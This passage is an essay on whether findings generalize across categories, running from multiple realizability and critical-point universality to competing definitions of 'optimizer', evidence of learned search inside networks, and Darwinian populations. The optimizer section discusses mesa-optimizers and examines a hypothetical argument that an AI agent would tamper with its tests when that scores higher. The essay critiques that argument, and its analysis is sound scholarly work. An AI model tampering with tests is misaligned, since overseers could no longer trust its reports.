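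The second test comes from Boyd and Khalidi. The spring and the circuit pass it because we can prove from their shared equation that both oscillate. Such a proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, so we only have to check that A meets them. If we rely on a mechanism instead, we have to check that it also operates in A.

The third test is a stricter form of entrenchment. A prediction that would probably have come true anyway is weak evidence for a category. Suppose a category makes some result nearly certain. Seeing that result multiplies the odds in the category's favour by only about 1.1 if it had a 90% chance without the category, but by about 20 if it had a 5% chance. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the periodic table to predict an undiscovered metal about six times as dense as water. The chemist who isolated the metal, gallium, four years later first measured its density as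 4.7 times that of water. Mendeleev suggested purifying the sample, and the new figure was 5.9.

A good record of predictions can partly make up for not knowing the mechanism. Breeders predicted the traits of calves long before anyone knew about genes, but those calves came from cattle much like the ones they had already bred. To predict how a system unlike any before it will behave, we need some idea of why the earlier predictions succeeded.

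The fourth test concerns Khalidi's background conditions, C. Physicists know that pressure changes the melting point of gold, so they know when to stop relying on the figure of 1337 K. The important difference between cases of the common cold is which virus the patient has, so a doctor who knows only the symptoms can't tell whether the last patient's treatment will work on the next.

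## Multiple realizability and universality

A higher-level property is multiply realizable when very different underlying mechanisms can produce it. The common cold is an example, because many unrelated viruses cause it. Functional kinds are especially likely to be multiply realizable. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether findings about some members of such a category carry over to others, mostly using minds and brains as their example. The clearest case in which findings do carry over comes from physics, and physicists can explain why.

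### Laws about money

According to Gresham's law, when two coins have the same legal value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) used this law to attack the view that every science must reduce to physics. In his strict sense of reduction, reducing an economic law S₁ → S₂ requires physical properties P₁ and P₂ that match S₁ and S₂ as a matter of natural law, and a law of physics P₁ → P₂.

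Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event. But some people pay with strings of shell beads, some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque. A physical description of all possible payments would be an enormous list joined by "or", and a physicist would see nothing in common among its items. Fodor thought this did not affect whether Gresham's law was true.

His account also explains why laws outside physics have exceptions. Suppose S₁ can take three physical forms, and only two of them lead, by physical law, to something that counts as S₂. In the third form, the economic law that S₁ leads to S₂ fails, although every law of physics still holds. Economists could remove such exceptions by treating each physical form of money as its own category, but they would lose any general law of money.

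Fodor showed how a law could hold across different materials. But he assumed that Gresham's law was true, so he didn't have to explain how observations of silver coins could support a prediction about shell beads.

### Jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that findings about some instances of a multiply realized kind often do not extend to the others. His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If the millions of green pieces of jade people have seen all turned out to be jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about the color of nephrite.

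The category "jade" therefore has the same fault as "mammodel". *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) gives a medical example, the category "arthritis or lupus". If ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, that is no evidence that it helps people with lupus.

An obvious objection is that we can split any category this way. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet we still generalize about emeralds. Kim replied that splitting a category doesn't undermine generalizations about it when its parts are alike in the relevant way, as emeralds from different continents are. We have no reason to assume that jadeite and nephrite are alike in that way.

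He then argued that pain is in the same position as jade:

1. A creature is in pain because of its physical state, and regularities about pain hold because of regularities among such physical states.
2. Each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it.
3. Scientific kinds group things by their causal powers.
4. The states that realize pain in humans, reptiles and imaginary Martians have different causal powers.
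5. So pain in general is not a scientific kind.

Suppose psychologists find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. That happens because of how human brains are wired, so we shouldn't expect it in Martians with different wiring. Kim still considered psychology a real science, because people's brains are similar enough for a science of human psychology. There could be another for Martians.

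Rejecting the second premise means accepting powers that appear at the higher level with no physical source, which few scientists would want to do. The fourth premise is easier to question, because two mechanisms can differ in most respects and still share the one that matters for a particular prediction, as the spring and the circuit do. Kim took this premise from his opponents, who had stressed how varied the realizers of pain could be.

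### Constraints, selection and corkscrews

Block gave two reasons to expect such sharing, the first of which he called the Disney Principle. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but anything that really thinks needs far more structure than a teacup has, and the laws of nature may allow few ways to build that structure. An eye, for instance, needs a material that lets light through without scrambling the image, and few materials do.

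The second reason is that selection, learning and deliberate design all favour what works. Pens made by rival companies, for example, share the property of not dissolving in their own ink. Such similarities are usually shallow when nothing else supports them, and nobody has found deep scientific generalizations about pens. Block expected deeper similarities where a task is so demanding that selection or design can meet it in only a few ways.

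These reasons also help to show which findings will carry over. The psychologist Roger Shepard studied how likely an animal is to apply what it has learned about one thing to another. The probability falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the two things in a suitable psychological space, both for pigeons judging colours and for people judging Morse code. Shepard also showed that generalizing in this way would serve a creature well, given simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings, so we can expect other evolved creatures to do the same. By contrast, US Air Force dentists noticed during the Second World War that some pilots in unpressurized planes felt the pain of old dental work again as their sinuses expanded. Natural selection would not have favoured this response, so we have little reason to expect it in a creature with a different nervous system.

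Like Khalidi, Block judged a category separately for each property. But his reasoning has to be applied carefully, because we can easily invent a story about why selection would favour a trait. For example, being distracted by pain seems useful because it makes us attend to an injury, but a person running from a bear with a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the pain.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that there is as much multiple realization as both sides had supposed. In *The Multiple Realization Book*, they argue that multiple realization requires two things to do the same job in relevantly different ways. A waiter's corkscrew with one hinged lever and a corkscrew with two levers qualify, but two corkscrews that differ only in the colour of their handles don't, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA,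 they add that an hourglass is not another way of making a watch, because it isn't enough like a watch.

Polger and Shapiro discuss an experiment in which researchers rerouted ferrets' retinal signals to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could still see, which looks like one ability in two kinds of tissue. But they saw less well than normal ferrets, and their vision was good to the extent that the hearing tissue had reorganised to resemble visual tissue. Memory is a harder case for Polger and Shapiro, since sea slugs, mice and people all have it. They answer that "memory" covers several abilities. Levin (2016), reviewing their book, found many of their arguments convincing but worried that they counted systems as physically alike too easily. If silicon circuits could count as relevantly similar to a brain, it would be hard to say what would be different.

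Even so, their cases show that two very different systems that appear to do the same thing may turn out, on closer measurement, to do somewhat different things. A law about one may then fail for the other.

### Eight fluids and a magnet

As a liquid and its vapour warm in a sealed container, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until their densities are equal at the critical temperature. In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim compared these densities for neon, argon, krypton, xenon, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane. Their critical temperatures range from about 44 K for neon to 290 K for xenon. But when he divided each temperature by the fluid's critical temperature, and each density by its critical density, the points for all eight fell close to a single curve.

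Write T for the temperature, T_c for the critical temperature and ρ_c for the critical density. Guggenheim's formula for the gap between the two densities was

(ρ_liquid − ρ_vapour) / ρ_c = 3.5 (1 − T/T_c)^β, with β about 0.33.

The critical exponent β measures how fast a quantity vanishes near a critical point. With β at one third, going from 8% below the critical temperature to 1% below it halves the gap. The older theory of Johannes van der Waals gives β = 0.5. It is a mean-field theory, meaning it treats each molecule as if it responded only to the average of all the others. At 1% below the critical temperature, it predicts a gap of 40% of the critical density, while Guggenheim's formula gives 75%.

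All eight fluids have small molecules with similar forces between them, so their shared curve is not very surprising. Water does not follow the whole curve, but near its critical point it has the same exponent as the others, and so do some magnets.

Physicists represent these magnets with the Ising model, a grid of arrows that can each point up or down. The energy is lower when neighbouring arrows agree. Above a critical temperature T_c, about as many arrows point up as down. Below it, most point the same way, and in three dimensions the size of the majority grows as (1 − T/T_c)^β, with β about 0.326. Careful measurements on fluids agree with this value.

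We can roughly match the two systems by dividing the fluid into small cells and calling a cell "up" if it contains a molecule and "down" if it is empty. The attraction between molecules then corresponds to the tendency of neighboring arrows to agree. But real molecules don't sit in cells, so we still need to know why such a crude picture gives the right exponent.

### How renormalization removes details

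Kenneth Wilson answered this in the early 1970s with the renormalization group, a method for tracking how the description of a system changes with scale. The version with blocks, which builds on an idea of Leo Kadanoff's, is the easiest to follow:

1. Write down the strength of every interaction between arrows, including those between distant arrows and within larger groups. Different materials start with different numbers.
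2. Divide the grid into blocks two arrows wide in each direction, and replace the eight arrows in each block with one that points the way most of them do.
3. Work out what interactions between the new arrows would give the same large-scale behaviour, and shrink the picture so that the blocks are as far apart as the old arrows were.
4. Repeat, and watch how the numbers change.

At the critical temperature the numbers settle at a fixed point, a set of values that another round leaves unchanged. This is possible because the system then looks much the same at every scale. *Universality Reduced* (Franklin, 2019) explains why this happens in a fluid. Turning liquid into vapour no longer takes extra energy, and the fluid becomes extremely easy to compress, so bubbles of vapour can grow to any size. These bubbles scatter light and can turn a clear fluid milky.

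Near the fixed point, each round multiplies any departure from it by a constant factor. Physicists call a departure irrelevant if the factor is below 1 and relevant if above 1. For the three-dimensional Ising model, the slowest irrelevant departure shrinks to about 56% of its size in each round, so only 0.3% of it remains after ten. Most of what distinguishes xenon from a magnet disappears in this way. The distance from the critical temperature is relevant, and it triples in each round.

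These factors also give the exponent β. In each round, the magnetization per arrow in the new picture grows by a factor of 1.43. Magnetization is proportional to the distance from the critical temperature, raised to the power β, so tripling that distance multiplies the magnetization by 3^β. So 3^β = 1.43, and β is about 0.326. The calculation doesn't use any property of a particular material.

Three features of the system do affect the result: the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the quantity that becomes ordered, and how far the interactions reach. Systems that match in all three belong to the same universality class.

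| System | β |
|---|---|
| Three dimensions, arrows up or down, short-range interactions | 0.326 |
| The same in two dimensions | 0.125 |
| Three dimensions, arrows free to point in any direction | about 0.37 |
| Three dimensions, arrows up or down, very long-range interactions | 0.5 |

Mean-field theory is right about systems in which each part responds to nearly all the others. It failed for Guggenheim's fluids because the forces between their molecules weaken quickly with distance.

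Physicists can make a confident prediction about a fluid they have never tested because they know which differences would change the result, so the fourth test decides this case. The prediction covers little beyond behaviour near the critical point. For example, we can't infer carbon monoxide's toxicity or boiling point from the critical exponent.

### Shared features and irrelevant differences

The Ising model is a minimal model, one that leaves out nearly everything about the systems it helps explain. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argued that the explanation comes from showing that the details distinguishing these systems don't affect the behaviour they share, not from features the model has in common with them.

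Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objected that this account makes explanation run both ways. If the model explains the fluid because both belong to one class, the fluid should explain the model equally well, but nobody thinks it does. He also argued that the account may reduce to the view it rejects, that models explain by sharing features with their targets, since having the same dimension and symmetry is itself a shared feature.

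Franklin requires an explanation of universality both to identify what the systems share and to show that their other differences don't matter. He disagrees with Robert Batterman about whether molecular physics can account for this. Batterman pointed out that the mathematics needs fluctuations of infinite size, which no beaker of fluid contains. Franklin treats the infinity as an approximation, since bubbles up to the size of the beaker are enough for the result to hold very nearly. In an earlier paper, *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, he argued that the version with blocks doesn't adequately explain universality but a version using continuous fields does, so the blocks are best seen as an illustration.

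*Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity* (Morita, 2026) compares the ideal gas law with renormalization. Both cover many substances, but the gas law's derivation leaves out the differences between gases from the start by assuming that molecules take up no room and don't attract each other, while renormalization starts with the differences and shows that they fade. The gas law is still useful because chemists have measured how far real gases depart from it. Without such measurements, leaving a detail out of a definition is no evidence that the detail doesn't matter. Someone who defines "optimizer" without mentioning how the system searches still has to show that the search method doesn't affect their conclusion.

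### Metabolism and networks

The success of universality in physics encouraged people to look for it in other fields. In *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, Rice argues that scientists often explain a pattern by building a minimal model in the same universality class as real systems with very different mechanisms. Outside physics, the evidence that systems share a class has often been a power law, a relation of the form y = cxᵃ. Supporters of self-organized criticality, the idea that many systems drive themselves to a critical point, also relied heavily on power laws.

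In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber found that the energy animals use at rest grows roughly as their mass to the power 3/4. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another would use 1,000 times as much energy. If energy use were proportional to surface area, the exponent would be 2/3 and the factor about 460. In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 exponent from the branching networks that carry blood and other supplies. They assumed that the network reaches the whole body, that its smallest branches are the same size in every species, and that evolution has minimized the energy spent on transport. They expected the result to hold for nearly all life.

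The data have been less consistent. In 2003 Craig White and Roger Seymour analysed 619 species of mammals, corrected for body temperature and digestion, and got an exponent close to 2/3. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues found that the line for mammals curves even on logarithmic axes, so no single exponent fits, and that the standard network model did not predict this curve. In the same year John DeLong and colleagues, including Brown, reported that energy use rises faster than mass in bacteria, roughly in proportion to it in single-celled organisms with nuclei, and more slowly in animals. The network model may still explain something about animals with blood vessels. But it assumes a particular kind of transport network, so it gives no reason to extend the exponent to organisms that lack one.

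In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert made a similar claim about networks. They proposed that many networks are scale-free, meaning that the share of nodes with k links falls as k to the power −γ, so a few hubs have very many links. They suggested that this happens because new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Their simplest model gives γ = 3, while their estimates for real networks were about 2.1 for the web, 2.3 for film actors who had worked together and 4 for a power grid. Unlike fluids in one universality class, these networks did not have the same exponent.

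Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested the claim that scale-free networks are common in 2019, using nearly 1,000 social, biological, technological and other networks. Only about 4% met their strictest definition of scale-free. For most networks, a log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail, fit the number of connections per node as well as or better than a power law. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues replied that real data never follow a pure power law. They counted a network as scale-free if its distribution approached a power law among the most connected nodes, and by that standard scale-free networks were not rare. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the definition, since a looser one includes more networks but implies less about each.

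Even a good fit may not support the conclusions people draw from it. Researchers had argued that the Internet, as a scale-free network, would survive random failures but collapse if someone attacked its hubs. In 2005 John Doyle and colleagues showed that networks of routers can have the same distribution of links per node but very different structures. Engineers put the routers with the most connections near the edge of the Internet, where each gathers traffic from many users with slow connections. Destroying one would cut off its users but leave the fast core running.

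## What counts as an optimizer

The dispute over scale-free networks was partly about how loose a definition should be, and the same problem arises with "optimizer". Writers on AI have used at least four definitions, and under one of them a ball rolling in a bowl is an optimizer.

### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky, whose 2008 forecast relied on this category, explained how to measure it in *Measuring Optimization Power*. We need a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, and a way to measure what share of all possible outcomes any group of them makes up. The optimization power behind an outcome x, in bits, is then

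−log₂ (share of possible outcomes at least as good as x).

If 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good.

The score depends heavily on how we measure outcomes. Suppose a ball comes to rest within 1 cm of the centre of a round bowl with a radius of 32 cm. Seen from above, that central disc is 1/1,024 of the bowl's area, so the ball scores 10 bits. If we measure by distance from the centre instead, the target is 1/32 of the range, and the same outcome scores 5 bits. The score also does not measure effort. Anyone who draws about a thousand candidates at random and keeps the best will score roughly 10 bits.

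Yudkowsky added a condition that excludes the ball. Something counts as an optimizer only if calling it one predicts its behaviour better than any simpler description does. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to adds no predictive power. The idea is useful when we can predict where a system will end up but not how it will get there. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster, for example, can predict that the grandmaster will win but not the grandmaster's moves. But this condition makes the category depend on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky suggested, in a reply to a reader, that this reasoning implies that checkers requires no optimization power, since a program can now play it perfectly.

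### Searching inside

The AI researcher Daniel Filan argued that a definition of an optimizer should refer to what happens inside the system, not only to its results. His first example was a bottle cap, which also hits a small target because it keeps in water that would otherwise spill or evaporate. Yudkowsky's condition excludes the cap, because "rigid lid" is a simpler description. Filan was uneasy with that answer, since a real optimizer might also be easy to predict for someone who had its source code. He therefore added the harder case of his liver, which is too complicated for a simple description. He would earn much less without it, but it would be odd to say that it is optimizing his bank balance.

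In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". They wanted to know when training might produce a neural network that is itself an optimizer, which they called a mesa-optimizer. By their definition, a person who designs a bottle cap is an optimizer, but the cap is only a product of optimization. They said the same of plants and most image classifiers.

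The definition has two requirements, and a system can meet one without the other. Many thermostats store a target temperature, but they turn the heating on below it and off above it without comparing alternatives. Natural selection lacks the objective, because nothing in a population of beetles stores a formula for fitness. Hubinger and colleagues described evolution as an optimizer, but they called this an "evocative analogy" that wouldn't survive intense scrutiny.

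### Converging despite disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint considers whole systems instead of looking for the part that does the optimizing. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, called the basin of attraction, into a smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². The slope of this function at x is 4x(x² − 2), and the program repeatedly moves x a little way against the slope. If each move is 0.05 times the slope, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, then 1.393, and settles at 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.8 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 1.354 and it converges as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.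 (The basin is smaller than Flint suggests, since a negative guess leads to −√2.)

Builders and their materials also form an optimizing system, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. A satellite does not qualify, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. The bottle cap does not qualify either, because the target, water inside the bottle, is no smaller than the basin, and a drop that gets out does not tend to return. As for the liver, Flint thought asking which organ does the optimizing made no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

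The ball in the bowl qualifies under Flint's definition, and so does a metal bar whose temperature evens out. A reviewer of the essay pointed out that Flint had more or less redefined an attractor, a standard idea in the mathematics of systems that change over time. An account of "optimization risks" based on this definition would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, although they need very different solutions.

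Other readers objected that the definition also leaves out too much. To minimize x² − 6x + 10, a program can work out the slope, 2x − 6, set it to zero and solve for x = 3. This program has no running estimate that could be disturbed, so it doesn't seem to be an optimizing system. Gradient descent on the same function is an optimizing system, even though it gives the same answer. The algebraic program doesn't meet the internal-search definition either, because it never compares candidates. Anyone who wants "optimizer" to cover everything that reliably finds the best answer needs a definition based on results, such as Yudkowsky's, but then faces the objection that such a definition also counts a bottle cap as an optimizer.

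Flint's verdicts also depend on which variables we choose to follow. The ball settles because friction turns its motion into heat, so its position becomes more predictable while the molecules around it become more disordered. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) treats this as a general constraint, under which an agent can lower the entropy, or disorder, of one part of the world only if total entropy does not fall. A closed physical system can therefore converge in some variables but not all.

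### Selection and control

Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people were using the word "optimizer" for two kinds of process. A selection process can try any candidate and get feedback on it, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path, and each turn it makes changes which turns are possible later. This difference affects how we measure optimization power. We can compare the output of a selection process with a randomly chosen candidate, but we have to compare the missile's path with paths it never took.

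Selection and control often occur together. A chess program has to control a single game, but it selects each move by searching through many possible continuations. An engineer may also run thousands of simulated flights to select a good controller.

Demski could not make the distinction between selection and control exact. A gambler choosing among slot machines can return to any machine at any time, which resembles selection, but Demski counted this as control because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull. Demski eventually suspected that "selection" and "control" might describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

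The table applies all four definitions to the same cases. Some verdicts come from the authors themselves, and the others follow from their definitions.

| Case | Small target | Internal search | Convergence | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No, "rigid lid" is simpler | No | No, lost water doesn't return | Neither |
| Ball in a bowl | No, "rolls downhill" is simpler | No | Yes, weakly | Neither |
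| Thermostat | No, its rule predicts it | No, it has a target but no search | Yes, together with the heater and room | Control |
| Natural selection | Yes | Not strictly, nothing stores the objective | Yes, where populations return to a well-adapted form | Selection |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its basin | Selection |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it wins from most positions | Control, with selection inside |
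| Language model | Yes, for fluent text | Depends on what training produced | Not in a single pass, but yes for an agent that keeps correcting its work | Control, sometimes with selection inside |

Only gradient descent and the chess program count as optimizers under every definition. The differences between the definitions may be easy to miss because these two examples are among the first that come to mind. The definitions differ most clearly on the ball and the thermostat, because both reliably reach a result without evaluating alternatives. The definitions don't settle whether gradient descent and natural selection also share their mathematics.

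### Computing an answer or recalling one

We can't fill in the language model's entry under internal search from its behaviour alone, because a network can give a good answer without searching for it. Beren Millidge described the two possibilities in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works out the best action afresh in each situation s:

action = the a that maximizes U(s, a).

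An amortised optimizer does its optimizing in advance. Training adjusts the parameters φ of a function f until f(s, φ) gives good answers for the situations s in the training data. After that, the system just evaluates f. The term comes from finance, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the heavy computation of training is spread over many later answers, each of which takes little computation.

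For example, a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas a network that recalls good moves must first learn from millions of games. In new conditions, a direct optimizer with enough extra computing power can settle on a move unlike any it has made before, while a purely amortized one is limited by how well it generalizes from its training. Many systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, used trained networks to guide a search, and people drive a familiar route out of habit but plan an unfamiliar one.

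In these terms, a mesa-optimizer appears when a network trained to recall answers learns to compute them instead. Millidge thought this would be difficult within a single pass through a language model, because the pass has a fixed length and can't loop or branch as a tree search does. Several groups have since looked inside trained networks to see whether it happens.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no built-in planner. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal state, whether a box would later be pushed off each square and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network dropped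 routes that turned out to be blocked, and when the researchers altered the routes in its internal state, its moves changed to match.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path replace it. When paths conflict, the network keeps the one with the strongest activation. After the researchers made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, a network trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level.

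This is good evidence of internal search. The network's objective is harder to find. The network marks where the targets are and favours strong paths, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't describe anything like a formula that scores complete plans. Whether this targeting and path preference count as an "explicitly represented" objective depends on how literally we take the phrase. The Sokoban network also repeats its layers several times before each move, so it has the loops that Millidge thought a language model's single pass lacked.

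The chess network Leela Chess Zero has no such loops, but it still looks ahead. Earlier research found that it represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one, even when it runs without its usual search program. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to longer lines and alternative moves. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) showed that the network doesn't always play the move it finds. The researchers read off the move preferred at each of its 15 layers and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. The late layers favoured safe play, and many of the winning moves involved a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the network's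 activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

In 97% of these cases, the part of the network that estimates who will win rated the winning move above the move the network played. So a network can contain a working search and evaluate the results soundly without choosing the move it rates as better. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they were assuming search would be enough to produce a coherent objective. The chess network is a reason to check that assumption for each system.

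The evidence about language models is weaker. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes attempts to predict later words from a model's internal state several words earlier. These attempts had little success with small models and modest success with larger ones. Even accurate predictions would not show that a model had compared alternatives, because someone reciting a memorized poem also knows what comes next.

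A fixed number of layers doesn't rule out a long search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes how a network with k layers, of the type used in language models, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead when searching for a path, which is 9 steps with 6 layers and 129 with 10. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can find this solution, though only with suitably chosen examples. A model that reasons in writing can also try an approach, reject it and try another, so the whole process may be a search even if each word comes from a single act of recall.

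### When the word changes meaning

Some conclusions follow from internal search alone. Suppose a system scores every candidate in a set and outputs the best one. If we give it a larger set that contains all the original candidates, the score of its output can't fall, because the previous best candidate is still available. So if its scoring is accurate, the system never does worse by its own objective when it has time to consider more candidates.

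This doesn't apply to a ball in a bowl. If there is a dent halfway down the side, the ball may stop there with a lower point a centimetre away. A system that searched a set of candidates including the lower point would choose it. The ball doesn't compare candidates, so it can't be given more time to compare them. Similarly, a faster chip won't help a thermostat find a better way to heat the room. Both are optimizers in Flint's sense, but the proof assumes a choice among scored candidates, which neither of them makes. The second of the four tests, whether a mechanism or proof explains the property, therefore decides this case.

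The same mistake is harder to notice when the system is more impressive:

1. An AI agent gets its code to pass the tests from many different starting points, and it recovers when something goes wrong.
2. Anything that does this is an optimizer.
3. An optimizer searches through the available plans and picks whichever scores highest.
4. So if tampering with the tests would score higher than fixing the code, the agent will find that plan and use it.

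Step 2 is true by Flint's definition and step 3 is roughly true by Hubinger's, but no single definition makes both true. A thermostat also brings a room to 20°C from many starting temperatures and recovers when someone opens a window. The same argument would imply that the thermostat considers other ways to heat the room, such as starting a fire. The conclusion may still be true of a particular agent, but supporting it would require observing what the agent does or finding the search inside it.

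The absence of search doesn't prove that a system is safe. Demski pointed out that a system that works like a very complicated thermostat could still push powerfully towards something its makers didn't want, without planning to betray them.

### A matter of degree

Defenders of the broad category can reply that optimization comes in degrees, so we shouldn't expect a sharp boundary. Flint imagined adding a robot that tries to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball can't roll past it, but the robot can lift the ball over. The ball alone and the ball with the robot are then two points on the same scale of robustness, with many possible systems in between. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits also comes in degrees, as does the mixture of computing and recalling in Millidge's hybrids.

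This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the category only because it has no sharp boundary. Temperature is very useful in physics, even though there is no exact point where cold becomes hot. But the scales for optimization can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, which different kinds of thermometer don't do. A tree is far more robust to damage than a chess program, since it can regrow from a stump while one wrong bit in memory can stop the program. Yet the tree would rank lower on a scale based on planning, because it doesn't compare plans and the chess program does.

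A conclusion can apply to different systems to different degrees if it depends on the quantity that the scale measures. For example, the more kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, the harder it is to stop by disturbing it. This follows almost directly from the definition of robustness, and it applies to trees, epidemics and AI agents alike. But a measure of robustness can't show whether a system will come up with a plan that nobody foresaw, because that depends on what the system does internally. The ball would reach the bottom whether the robot planned a way over the barrier or followed a fixed rule for lifting balls over walls.

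## Natural selection outside biology

Natural selection also comes in degrees, although people usually define it as if a population either undergoes it or doesn't. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents.

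Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve while these conditions hold. The conditions don't refer to genes or even living things, and Darwin had already applied natural selection to languages.

The argument about aliens in *The Selfish Machine* relies on a claim from Richard Dawkins's 1983 essay "Universal Darwinism", that natural selection is the only known source of complex adaptations. People also use the essay's title for a different claim, that anything meeting the conditions for natural selection will evolve. In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore (2018) makes this claim about information, which she says inevitably evolves whenever it is copied with variation and selection. Arguments that extend natural selection to firms, ideas and AI systems depend more on Blackmore's claim than on Dawkins's.

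### Meeting the conditions without adapting

A population can meet all three conditions and stay exactly the same. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the trait is wealth and each child has one parent. Suppose there are four rich people, four comfortable ones and four poor ones:

- Two of the rich have two rich children each, and the other two have one comfortable child each.
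- Two of the comfortable have one comfortable child each, and the other two have one poor child each.
- Two of the poor have one poor child each, and the other two have none.

Richer people have more children, and children resemble their parents. The heritability is 0.74, on a scale where 1 means that a difference between parents reappears in full between their children. But the next generation again has four people of each kind, because enough children end up poorer than their parents to offset the larger families of the rich.

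Heredity can also be too weak for changes to accumulate. Suppose selection raises a population's average score on some trait by one point in each generation, and offspring keep a fraction r of their parents' lead over the original level. If the lead is D in one generation, in the next it is

r(D + 1),

which levels off at r/(1 − r). When r is one half, the population gains half a point, then a quarter, then an eighth, and never gets more than one point ahead. When r is 0.99 it can get 99 points ahead, and with perfect heredity there is no limit. The population with weak heredity has variation, heredity and differences in fitness throughout, but nobody should expect it to evolve anything as complicated as an eye.

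### From marginal to paradigm cases

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore placed populations on a scale. Paradigm Darwinian populations, such as most animal species, can evolve new and complicated structures. Marginal ones more or less fit the definition, but selection does little in them. Five parameters help to place a population:

| Parameter | High | Low |
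|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | DNA | an anecdote that people retell from memory |
| Abundance of variation | a species that reproduces sexually | a computer virus that makes only exact copies |
| Competition | seedlings crowding into one patch of light | bacteria with plenty of food and space |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | fur, where each extra millimetre helps a little | a password, where nine correct letters out of ten are useless |
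| Dependence on intrinsic traits | outrunning a predator | happening to stand where lightning didn't strike |

A fitness landscape assigns each possible variant its level of reproductive success. If the landscape is smooth, small changes to a variant have small effects on its success, so a population can improve step by step. Competition matters because it makes one variant's success reduce that of the others. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) treats competition to reproduce as a core attribute of paradigm cases. Heredity works best when it is very accurate but not perfect, since perfect copying would produce no new variants.

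People can also move a population along this scale on purpose. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky described a proposal to encrypt the instructions microscopic machines would use to copy themselves, so that one wrong bit would scramble the whole text. A copying error would then produce a broken machine instead of a slightly different one, leaving almost no working variants for selection to act on.

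### Firms and their routines

In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that a firm's routines play the role of genes. A routine is an established way of doing something, such as checking a loan application, and it usually survives changes of staff. Profitable firms expand, so their routines spread through the industry. Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen later defended the more general claim that Darwinian principles apply to social as well as biological populations. They accepted that the principles explain little without details of how a particular population passes on information.

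Yudkowsky thought that corporations copy themselves too poorly for selection to achieve much. Companies sometimes create spin-offs, but much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, who can't be copied. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, the effects of selection can't accumulate for much longer than that. DNA, by contrast, picks up roughly one error per hundred million letters in each generation. Evolution depends on this accuracy because a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes hundreds of generations to spread and has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all.

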